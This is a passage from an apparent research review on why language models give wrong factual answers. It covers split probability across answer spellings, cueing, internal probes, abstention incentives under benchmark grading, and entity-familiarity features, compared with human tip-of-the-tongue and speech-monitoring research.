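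Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had already described competition between wordings in *Surface Form Competition*. They pointed out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one concept, so a wrong option in a multiple-choice test can get more probability than the right one. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this can't happen if the probability outside the answer options is smaller than the gap between the top two, because reassigning it then can't change the winner. In the cathedral example, the split did decide the result, which was possible because the gap between "Mos" and "Saint" is 0.068 and 0.444 of the probability lies elsewhere.

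Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right concept had a probability of at least 0.2. Among nine instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The cut-off of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the share also rose with model size for cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.4.

The right answer appeared to be a serious candidate in nearly half of the largest Llama's errors. Most of these cases are ambiguous, though, because the right and wrong answers begin with the same token. Otherwise, they would be strong evidence for the recall view.

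### Answers that share a first token

Suppose the right answer is "Adam Smith" and the model says "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, although the model may have been going to answer "Adam Levine" from the start. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model similarly picked a token that could begin an accepted answer. The remaining errors are a stricter test, because the model gave the right concept a probability of at least 0.2 and then picked a token that couldn't begin any accepted answer.

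| Instruction-tuned model | Errors in 3,000 questions | All commitment failures | Shared first token | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 14% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 35% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 12% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 24% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 37% | 10.2% |

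The last three columns are shares of the errors. The share of strict cases rises from 3% to 10% in Llama, but most of the increase in commitment failures comes from shared first tokens. In Qwen, the strict share stops rising at 9 billion parameters.

Strict grading may inflate the larger figure further. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong unless it contained an accepted answer word for word. A correct but shorter form of the accepted answer would therefore count as an error, even though the model would have given the right concept a high probability. The largest Llama scored 45% under this rule on questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In the cueing study, where a language model graded answers by meaning, the same Llama scored 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. The prompts differed, but strict grading probably accounts for some of the gap.

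The cathedral example is not typical even of the strict cases. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the right concept typically had at least 99% of its probability on a single spelling, so there was hardly any split to repair. The wrong token alone was typically 1.45 times as probable as the whole right concept in Llama and 1.65 times as probable in Qwen, compared with only 0.62 times for "Mos" in the cathedral example.

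Yeom and colleagues merged different spellings of an answer before choosing the most probable one. This corrected about 2% of the strict cases in the largest instruction-tuned models and 6% to 7% in the base models of the same size. They appear to have grouped only close variants such as "Paris" and "paris", so they may have missed pairs like "Saint" and "C". Even perfect merging couldn't help when the wrong token is more probable than all spellings of the right answer combined.

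In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the paper compares strict cases with right answers that also had at least 0.2 probability on the right concept. The strict cases had much less total probability on that concept, averaging about 0.26 against 0.79 for the right answers. These totals are in the appendix, although the paper describes the two groups as having the same support for the right concept. The lower total explains why the best single spelling averaged only 0.26 in the strict cases and 0.78 in the right answers, so that gap is not evidence that split spellings matter more, as it seems to be.

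### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model follow requests. According to Yeom and colleagues, it makes a model's choices more decisive, whether they are right or wrong. In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size among instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. It stayed around 0.3 in base models of similar sizes.

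Tuning changed the confidence of commitment failures more clearly than their share of all errors. That share was 40% in the largest Llama base model and 47% in the tuned version. In the largest Qwen, it was 42% before tuning and 41% after.

A model that gives a wrong token a probability of 0.57 looks fairly certain, but the right answer can still have a probability of 0.2 or more. This may help explain what *HACK* calls certainty misalignment, where a model makes a confident error on a question it can answer under another prompt.

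It is unclear how far these findings apply to longer answers. Yeom and colleagues also asked the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to answer in full sentences, and measured the probability it gave the right concept just before the answer appeared. For wrong answers, the main text reports an average of 0.77, while an appendix reports almost zero. These figures can't both describe the same set of errors, so only the paper's results on short answers are usable.

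### Where the answer goes wrong

The two studies seem to disagree about how often wrong answers begin with the right token. Sok and colleagues locate most failures at the first token. Averaged over their 16 models, only 7.4% of wrong answers began with the right one. In Yeom and colleagues' study, the share was at least 12% to 37% in the instruction-tuned models.

Part of the difference comes from how they counted. Sok and colleagues used the first token of a single preferred answer, while Yeom and colleagues used a set of typically 12 to 20 tokens, taken from all accepted names with and without capitals. Yeom and colleagues apparently didn't exclude "The", so if one accepted name starts with "The", many wrong answers could appear to start correctly. Their grading would also have counted more right answers as errors.

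First-token cueing can't correct an error when the model has already written the cued token, such as "Adam". After a shared first token, the wrong continuation is sometimes almost settled and sometimes still open. In the largest tuned models, the entropy of the second token was only 0.05 to 0.10 when the first two tokens both matched an accepted answer, so the model had practically no alternatives. It was 0.43 to 0.59 when the second token differed from every accepted answer. The first token therefore decides many answers, but some still go wrong at the second.

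The cueing study also shows how far the first token of the right answer usually ranked below the model's top choice. This table groups errors by that token's rank among all the tokens the model could have picked.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
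| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that only about a third of the corrected errors had the right start in second to fifth place. In most of the others, it was much further down. This explains how the cue can correct up to half of the errors when only 3% to 10% are strict commitment failures. Even when the model would almost never produce the right answer unaided, it can complete it easily once given the start.

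Even then, the right first token is often not enough to produce the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a different paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, edited the internal state of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters just before the first token, raising the right token's score to a level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, the right token then ranked highest in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Similarly, in the cueing study, at least half of the errors remained even with the right first token.

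### Naming an object from its description

Trivia answers differ from the words people usually have on the tip of their tongue, so a closer comparison is to describe an object and ask for its name. Xu and colleagues (2024), in a third paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that models do this well with greedy decoding and a few examples. On a separate set of 200 words with human-written descriptions, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model produced the right word 74% of the time. But the study didn't examine the failures separately.

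Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, examined the failures of three small models on 200 common nouns. Sometimes a model couldn't name an object but could pick out its description from four options. If the model failed only to retrieve the name, its internal activity should represent these objects as consistently as the ones it can name. The test compared the activity produced by a description with the activity produced by its paraphrase.

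Phi-3-mini did no worse on the unnamed objects than on similar named ones. SmolLM2 did worse on the unnamed objects, but that result didn't hold up in further checks, and there were too few suitable pairs to draw a conclusion about Qwen2. The two main comparisons used only 34 and 30 pairs of objects. Cárdenas Piepereit had also planned to give the models first letters and first syllables as hints, which would have been the closest match to the human experiments, but didn't run those tests.

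### The tests for blocked access

The best evidence that a model's access to the right answer is sometimes blocked comes from errors that both the cue and the model's own reasoning can correct. Based on combined figures from the cueing study, these make up about 36% of errors in the smaller Llama and 29% in the larger. These percentages are probably somewhat too high because they include lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain all the corrections.

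The models are worse than people at recognizing the right answer. They prefer the right start to an answer over a comparable wrong one more often than chance, but usually not over the wrong start they produced themselves. This is evidence that the models have some relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that they have the complete fact and only failed to produce it.

Under greedy decoding, a model should repeat the same error every time it is asked the same question, whether it lacks the fact or can't reach it. Kim and colleagues therefore tested consistency across 30 rewordings of the question, several instructions and five decoding settings. The rewordings added almost no information about the answer, so this test largely avoids the problem with first letters. Some errors disappeared under at least one version, which would suggest blocked access.

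However, one success is again weak evidence that the right answer was within reach. Among questions that the models first got wrong and later got right, they answered the typical question correctly in only 13% to 17% of its rewordings. Lucky guesses or a weakly stored fact could produce the same pattern. How common a fact is doesn't show which explanation is right either, since people and models both have more trouble recalling rare items, even when they have stored them.

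Blocked access therefore describes a substantial minority of these errors well, but the tests can't fully separate it from weak storage. Random sampling didn't cause the errors in either the cueing study or the study of commitment failures, because both used greedy decoding.

In some cases, random sampling would have done better than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always starts the answer about Saint Basil's Cathedral incorrectly, with "Mos", while sampling at temperature 1 would start it correctly about half the time.

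## Whether internal probes find knowledge that the model has

Cueing tests and answer probabilities both depend on a model's output, so they would miss any fact stored in the weights in a form that hardly affects that output. Researchers look for such facts with probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does. Some researchers conclude that models hold knowledge they can't express, while others think the probes are detecting something simpler.

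### How a truthfulness probe works

To train a truthfulness probe, researchers feed a model many questions together with answers that they have marked right or wrong. At a chosen layer and token, they record the thousands of numbers in the model's representation, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

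Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and constant *b*, not the language model. If the probe then works on questions it hasn't seen, the information must come from the model's activity, because a classifier this small can't have learned the answers itself. But the probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany right answers in the training examples, such as a famous subject, rather than truth.

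Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, applied probes to the exact tokens of the answer. They also had a probe choose among 30 answers sampled from the model. On one set of questions that the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy from 11% to 53%. The model must sometimes have produced the right answer to these questions, or the probe could not have chosen it.

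The probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities on tasks they weren't trained on, although they transferred somewhat between factual tasks. A probe that detected truth in general should have done better.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a definition that researchers can test. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and count how often a scoring method gives the right answer the higher score:

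$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if *K* is clearly higher for a score based on its internal activity than for any score based on its output probabilities. The internal score came from a probe. The output scores were the model's probability of producing the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and its probability of calling the answer correct when asked to judge it.

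One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2.

| Candidate | Right? | Chance of producing it | Chance of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
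| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above the wrong ones, which counts as perfect knowledge because the measure depends only on the order of the scores. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so if it were used to classify each answer as right or wrong, it would have labelled all six candidates wrong.

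Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The candidates for each question were the greedy answer, 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and the dataset's answer if the model hadn't produced it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one. With a normal mixture of successes and failures, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

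The probe did better than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40%, the difference between *K* values of 0.5 and 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was already good at judging answers when asked.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the candidates. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

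Sampling noise can't explain these cases. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 0.004% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws ($0.99^{1000}$), so an answer that never appears almost certainly had a probability below 1%. The model therefore assigned the right answer too little probability before any draw, and a lower temperature would have made that answer even rarer.

Greedy decoding got about 79% of the questions wrong, so these cases, 9% of the questions, make up roughly one error in nine. Among questions that the model never got right in 1,000 attempts, the probe ranked the right answer first for about one in six.

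Some of these successes could be luck. With only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single right answer first 20% of the time. Luck matters much less for questions about spouses, which have more than 200 different candidates each on average, judging by the published counts.

### Familiar subjects and easy questions

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a truthfulness probe may detect when a model is drawing on stored associations, whether or not they lead to the truth. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. For an obscure person, it may produce a city with no particular link to the name.

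Cheang and colleagues sorted the model's errors by blocking its attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) met this condition. The best probe scored 0.69 at distinguishing these errors from right answers and 0.93 at distinguishing the other errors from right answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability the model gave its answer scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the same two comparisons.

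Probes work worst on associated errors, which is a problem for the recall view because these are the errors where hidden knowledge would be most interesting. They resemble answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, where a familiar wrong answer may be blocking the right one. The objection applies less to *Inside-Out*, whose probe compared answers to the same question, so the subject was equally familiar for each candidate answer.

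Probes may also detect how hard a question is, which any competent model's activity could reflect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that another model's activity doesn't contain. They recorded models' activity at the end of each question, before any answer. They then trained probes to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly, using either that model's own activity or a different model's.

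On the full test sets, another model's activity predicted a model's success about as well as the model's own activity did, for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. This suggests that the probes mostly detect how hard a question is, but any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the model's own activity was the better predictor in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

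The advantage is small. In a version of the comparison that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, it ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three models and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. The published percentages imply that the own-model probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. Part of the advantage may arise because the other model's signal about its own success predicts the wrong outcome for the first model when the two disagree. Even then, models would carry some information specific to themselves.

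Even a clear advantage would not show that a model holds a fact it fails to produce, because these probes predict success from the question alone. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in a question accounted for much of the predictive power on factual questions, which suggests that the probes respond to how familiar the question is. Familiar questions can likewise give people a tip-of-the-tongue feeling when they haven't learned the answer well.

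### A misplaced threshold

Sometimes the information that a probe finds has also reached the model's output scores, and only the last step, from scores to answer, goes wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) demonstrated this readout explanation with a logic task. Models were given a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and one change of meaning made each of the others invalid.

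Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activity scored 0.964. But the model's output scores also contained most of this information. If the model has to choose between the two words, its answer depends only on the margin between their logits:

$$m = u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}, \qquad \text{answer YES if } m > 0$$

Every margin was above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, but margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with a score of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose the new threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it shifted the average margin to almost exactly zero.

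| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Score of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Score of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The probe still scored 0.817 when the model was given the conclusion without the premises, so some of the signal it used had little to do with logic. For example, negating a sentence can make it sound implausible on its own.

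The task was to check inferences, and the prompt contained everything the model needed, so the result doesn't apply directly to recalling facts. A yes-or-no question has one threshold to correct, but when a model has to name an author, raising the score of the right name requires knowing which name is right.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out* either, because *K* depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and adding the same constant to every score leaves that order unchanged. The threshold problem does seem to affect the Volvo example, where Gemma gave four of the six candidates a probability above 0.9 of being correct, including two wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at those verdicts would underestimate how well the model could rank the answers.

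Villuri and colleagues' other warning does bear on *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the text features scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could spot without examining the models' internals.

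The short names in *Inside-Out* contain fewer clues to whether an answer is right. But every right answer in the probe's training set matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2. The probe may partly have learned what the dataset's names look like, which would raise its scores for the right answers that the researchers added later. That wouldn't help it choose between two well-formed names.

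### From readable to used

For a probe result to support recall failure, the probe should do better than both the model's output scores and a probe on another model's activity. It should also work on new kinds of question, and changing the activity it reads should change the model's answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compare the probe with output scores and test it on new questions, but only of the same four kinds. They report neither a comparison with another model's activity nor a test of whether changing the activity changes the answer.

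Newer studies find more transfer than Orgad and colleagues did, with odd exceptions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements. In early layers, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, they handled both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four in Llama-3.3-70B, but that a probe trained on one kind of lying scored only 0.28 on them. A single test set can therefore make a probe look much more general than it is.

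It is harder to show that the information a probe finds causes the model's answer, because a model's activity contains much that doesn't affect its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of simple shapes and asked whether a particular object was present. Probes could read the colours of other objects almost perfectly, although nobody had asked about them.

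Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the information a truthfulness probe uses affects a model's answers. They told a Gemma model either to be truthful or to deceive, split its activity into separate features, and switched some of them off. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random sets. Some of the information the probe uses therefore affects the answer, but the probe's weights alone weren't enough to identify which parts.

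Other results suggest a weaker link between what probes detect and what models answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), removing a corrupted value that a probe had detected cut the probe's alarm rate from at least 96% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models whose internal activity matched the evidence in the prompt when their yes-or-no answers did not, but the direction that the probe read could not be used to switch the answer.

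Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on factual questions is only correlational. They suggest changing the activity that their probes read and checking whether this makes the model's answers right or wrong.

### Recognition without recall

Gekhman and colleagues compare their findings to tip-of-the-tongue states and to the difference between understanding a word and producing it. The comparison fits in one respect. The probe scores an answer that the researchers supply, so it tests recognition, and people also recognise many words they can't recall. After a tip-of-the-tongue state, for example, they can often pick the right word from four options. Ranking the right spouse above 200 other names is a much harder test, although a model might manage it partly by ruling out people it associates with somebody else.

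But a person recognises the word without help, while in *Inside-Out* the researchers trained a classifier to rank the candidate answers. The nearest human equivalent would be a brain scan that distinguished the right name from the wrong ones while the person remained unsure. When Gemma itself scored the candidates for the Volvo question, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally.

The model's own judgement of a proposed answer is the closer parallel to human recognition. In *Inside-Out*, these judgements ranked candidate answers better than the probability of producing them did, for every model and kind of question. This shows, without a probe, that the models could recognise some answers they were unlikely to give.

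## Why models answer when they cannot recall, and people often stop

A fourth view of hallucination starts from the fact that a model can say it doesn't know when it can't reach the right answer. Noise, a missing fact or a failed recall can explain why the model has no right answer to give, but not why it answers anyway.

How often a model declines to answer greatly affects its error rate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how well models describe entities from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were each right 38.8% of the time, but Gemma hallucinated in 58.7% of cases and Llama in 30%. Llama declined about 31% of the questions, and Gemma fewer than 3%.

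Questions about things that don't exist isolate the decision to answer, because there is no fact to store or recall. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 species with made-up Latin names, and to answer "NA" for any unknown species. GPT-5-nano classified 0.5% of the invented species, and Llama-3.2-3B classified 92%. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce such a wide range.

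### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point. Guessing never scores worse than declining, and developers who choose the version of a model with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses.

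*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) continues this line of research. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no instructions about scoring and then with an instruction to always guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
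| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models were given no instructions, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without instructions came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

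GPT-5-mini also appears to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Telling it to guess added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so if its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the added guesses were right. About 43% of the answers it had chosen to give were right, which is much better, but more than half were still wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that some school exams have used for decades, which is to take off points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score for answering is

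$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above *t*. The table shows the expected score at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
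| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, since neither a student nor a model can adjust to an unknown rule. The *Nature* paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a reward for declining that is equivalent to the penalty. The models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

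This result limits the incentive argument. The models responded to the incentive but overestimated their chances of being right, and a fairer grading rule doesn't correct this overconfidence unless training does. Developers can also choose to accept lower benchmark scores, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowered its accuracy. And base models produce falsehoods before any grading, as the pretraining bound implies. Grading plausibly explains why guessing survives later training, but no experiment here compares the same model trained under both kinds of grading.

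### Whether tests now penalise guessing

The best-known tests have changed little. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reported that four other widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave no credit for declining to answer. It adds that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is also used to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. When it is used this way, its grading rule shapes the model directly, as well as influencing which finished model a developer prefers.

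Some newer tests do penalise errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but it doesn't tell the systems the rule. A more prominent benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the threshold is 50%. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

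The leading models now score well above zero, but they still differ greatly in how often they guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. The equivalent figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark also makes up 10% of the company's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucinations on it makes up 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly, answers a quarter wrongly, and declines to answer the rest, one more guess helps its ranking only if the guess has at least a 67% chance of being right. That is a substantial penalty for guessing, but another 10% of the ranking comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of expert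 knowledge and reasoning that counts only right answers.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Grading may explain why a model tends to guess, but not why it answers one question and declines the next. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the reason inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They called a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

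Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers boosted this feature in a small chat model, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. When they boosted a known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without the boost.

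The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that later training linked refusals to an existing recognition signal. They also found that the unknown-name features weakened the attention that carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, this transfer is the last of three steps.

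Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its Claude models. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the model refuses to answer by default and that features for known entities suppress this refusal. In Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), the researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, and it declined to answer. When they activated the features for a known answer, it said that Batkin played chess.

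The mechanism can go wrong without any intervention if a name is familiar but the facts are missing or inaccessible. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a correct title. Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments on tip-of-the-tongue states suggest that familiarity misleads people too, but people in that state get stuck instead of answering as the model did.

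The evidence that models normally decide this way is weaker than these experiments suggest. Ferrando and colleagues boosted features with a push about twice as large as the model's whole normal activity at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, instead copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a similar question about a known one. With *Y* for the rate of declining and *Z* for the feature's value, the share of the natural difference that the copy reproduces is

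$$\rho = \frac{Y(\text{known},\,Z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known},\,Z_{\text{known}})}{Y(\text{unknown},\,Z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known},\,Z_{\text{known}})}$$

Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known names and 60% about unknown ones. If copying the unknown-name feature's value from the second group into the first raises the 10% to 15%, the feature reproduces 5 of the 50 percentage points between the groups, a share of 0.1. Che and Li confirmed that strongly boosting this feature makes Gemma decline, but values within the normal range reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. A separate direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at normal values, so the test can detect such effects.

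Familiarity may still matter through other features. Che and Li found that copying a broader measure of familiarity had a strong effect in a Llama model, but removing it had little effect. Several parts of the model may carry the same information, so no single feature is essential.

Models can also answer when their internal activity clearly signals that a name is unknown. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested Gemma 2 on questions about capitals that differed only in the entity. An internal signal scored 0.978 at detecting unknown cases, while uncertainty in the model's output scored 0.552, barely better than guessing. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the Polish Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, even though their internal activity identified the names as unfamiliar almost perfectly. This signal was strong even at 1.5 billion parameters, but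 the 11-billion-parameter model still hardly ever declined to answer.

Gemma-4-12B often declined when given the same prompts, so the prompts don't explain why other models answered. It refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 7 of 42 well-known ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also separates a model's internal familiarity with a name from its policy on declining. But even a perfect policy based on familiarity would miss many errors, since a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia is familiar with both places.

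### How speakers stop themselves

Psychologists distinguish between judging how well one's own thinking is going and acting on that judgement. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, call these monitoring and control. The Bielik models have a signal that could support monitoring, but they have little control. Human speakers have both but use them imperfectly.

Willem Levelt (1983) proposed that speakers check their words with the same system they use to understand other people. An inner loop checks planned words before the speaker says them, and an outer loop checks spoken words as the speaker hears them. One speaker in Levelt's recordings began to say "vertical" but stopped after the first sound, too soon to have heard the mistake, and said "horizontal".

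Michael Motley, Carl Camden and Bernard Baars (1982) found signs of the inner check in speakers who made no audible mistake. They used word pairs that become obscene if their first sounds are swapped. Speakers' skin showed a stronger emotional response to these pairs even when they said them correctly, which suggests they had formed the obscene version and suppressed it.

Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz (2011) argued that speakers don't need to listen to themselves to detect an error. In Dell's network, the right word usually wins by a clear margin. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active, the conflict between them signals a possible error. Nozari and colleagues found that how well people with aphasia noticed their own errors depended on their ability to produce words, not to understand them. This favours conflict over the inner loop as the way speakers detect errors, though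 they may use both.

A language model also has a measure of conflict, which is how close its top two tokens are in probability. In both people and models, conflict does not reveal an error when the wrong word is much stronger than its competitors.

A warning stops a speaker only if it is strong enough. Nozari and Christopher Hepner (2019) described this as a threshold. A speaker with a loose threshold says the leading word at once, while one with a strict threshold waits until a word is clearly ahead, which takes longer but produces fewer errors. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith (1996) studied the same trade-off in memory. People who could leave questions unanswered gave fewer answers but got a higher share of them right, and they became more selective when the penalty for errors was larger. Kalai and colleagues' penalty should work the same way.

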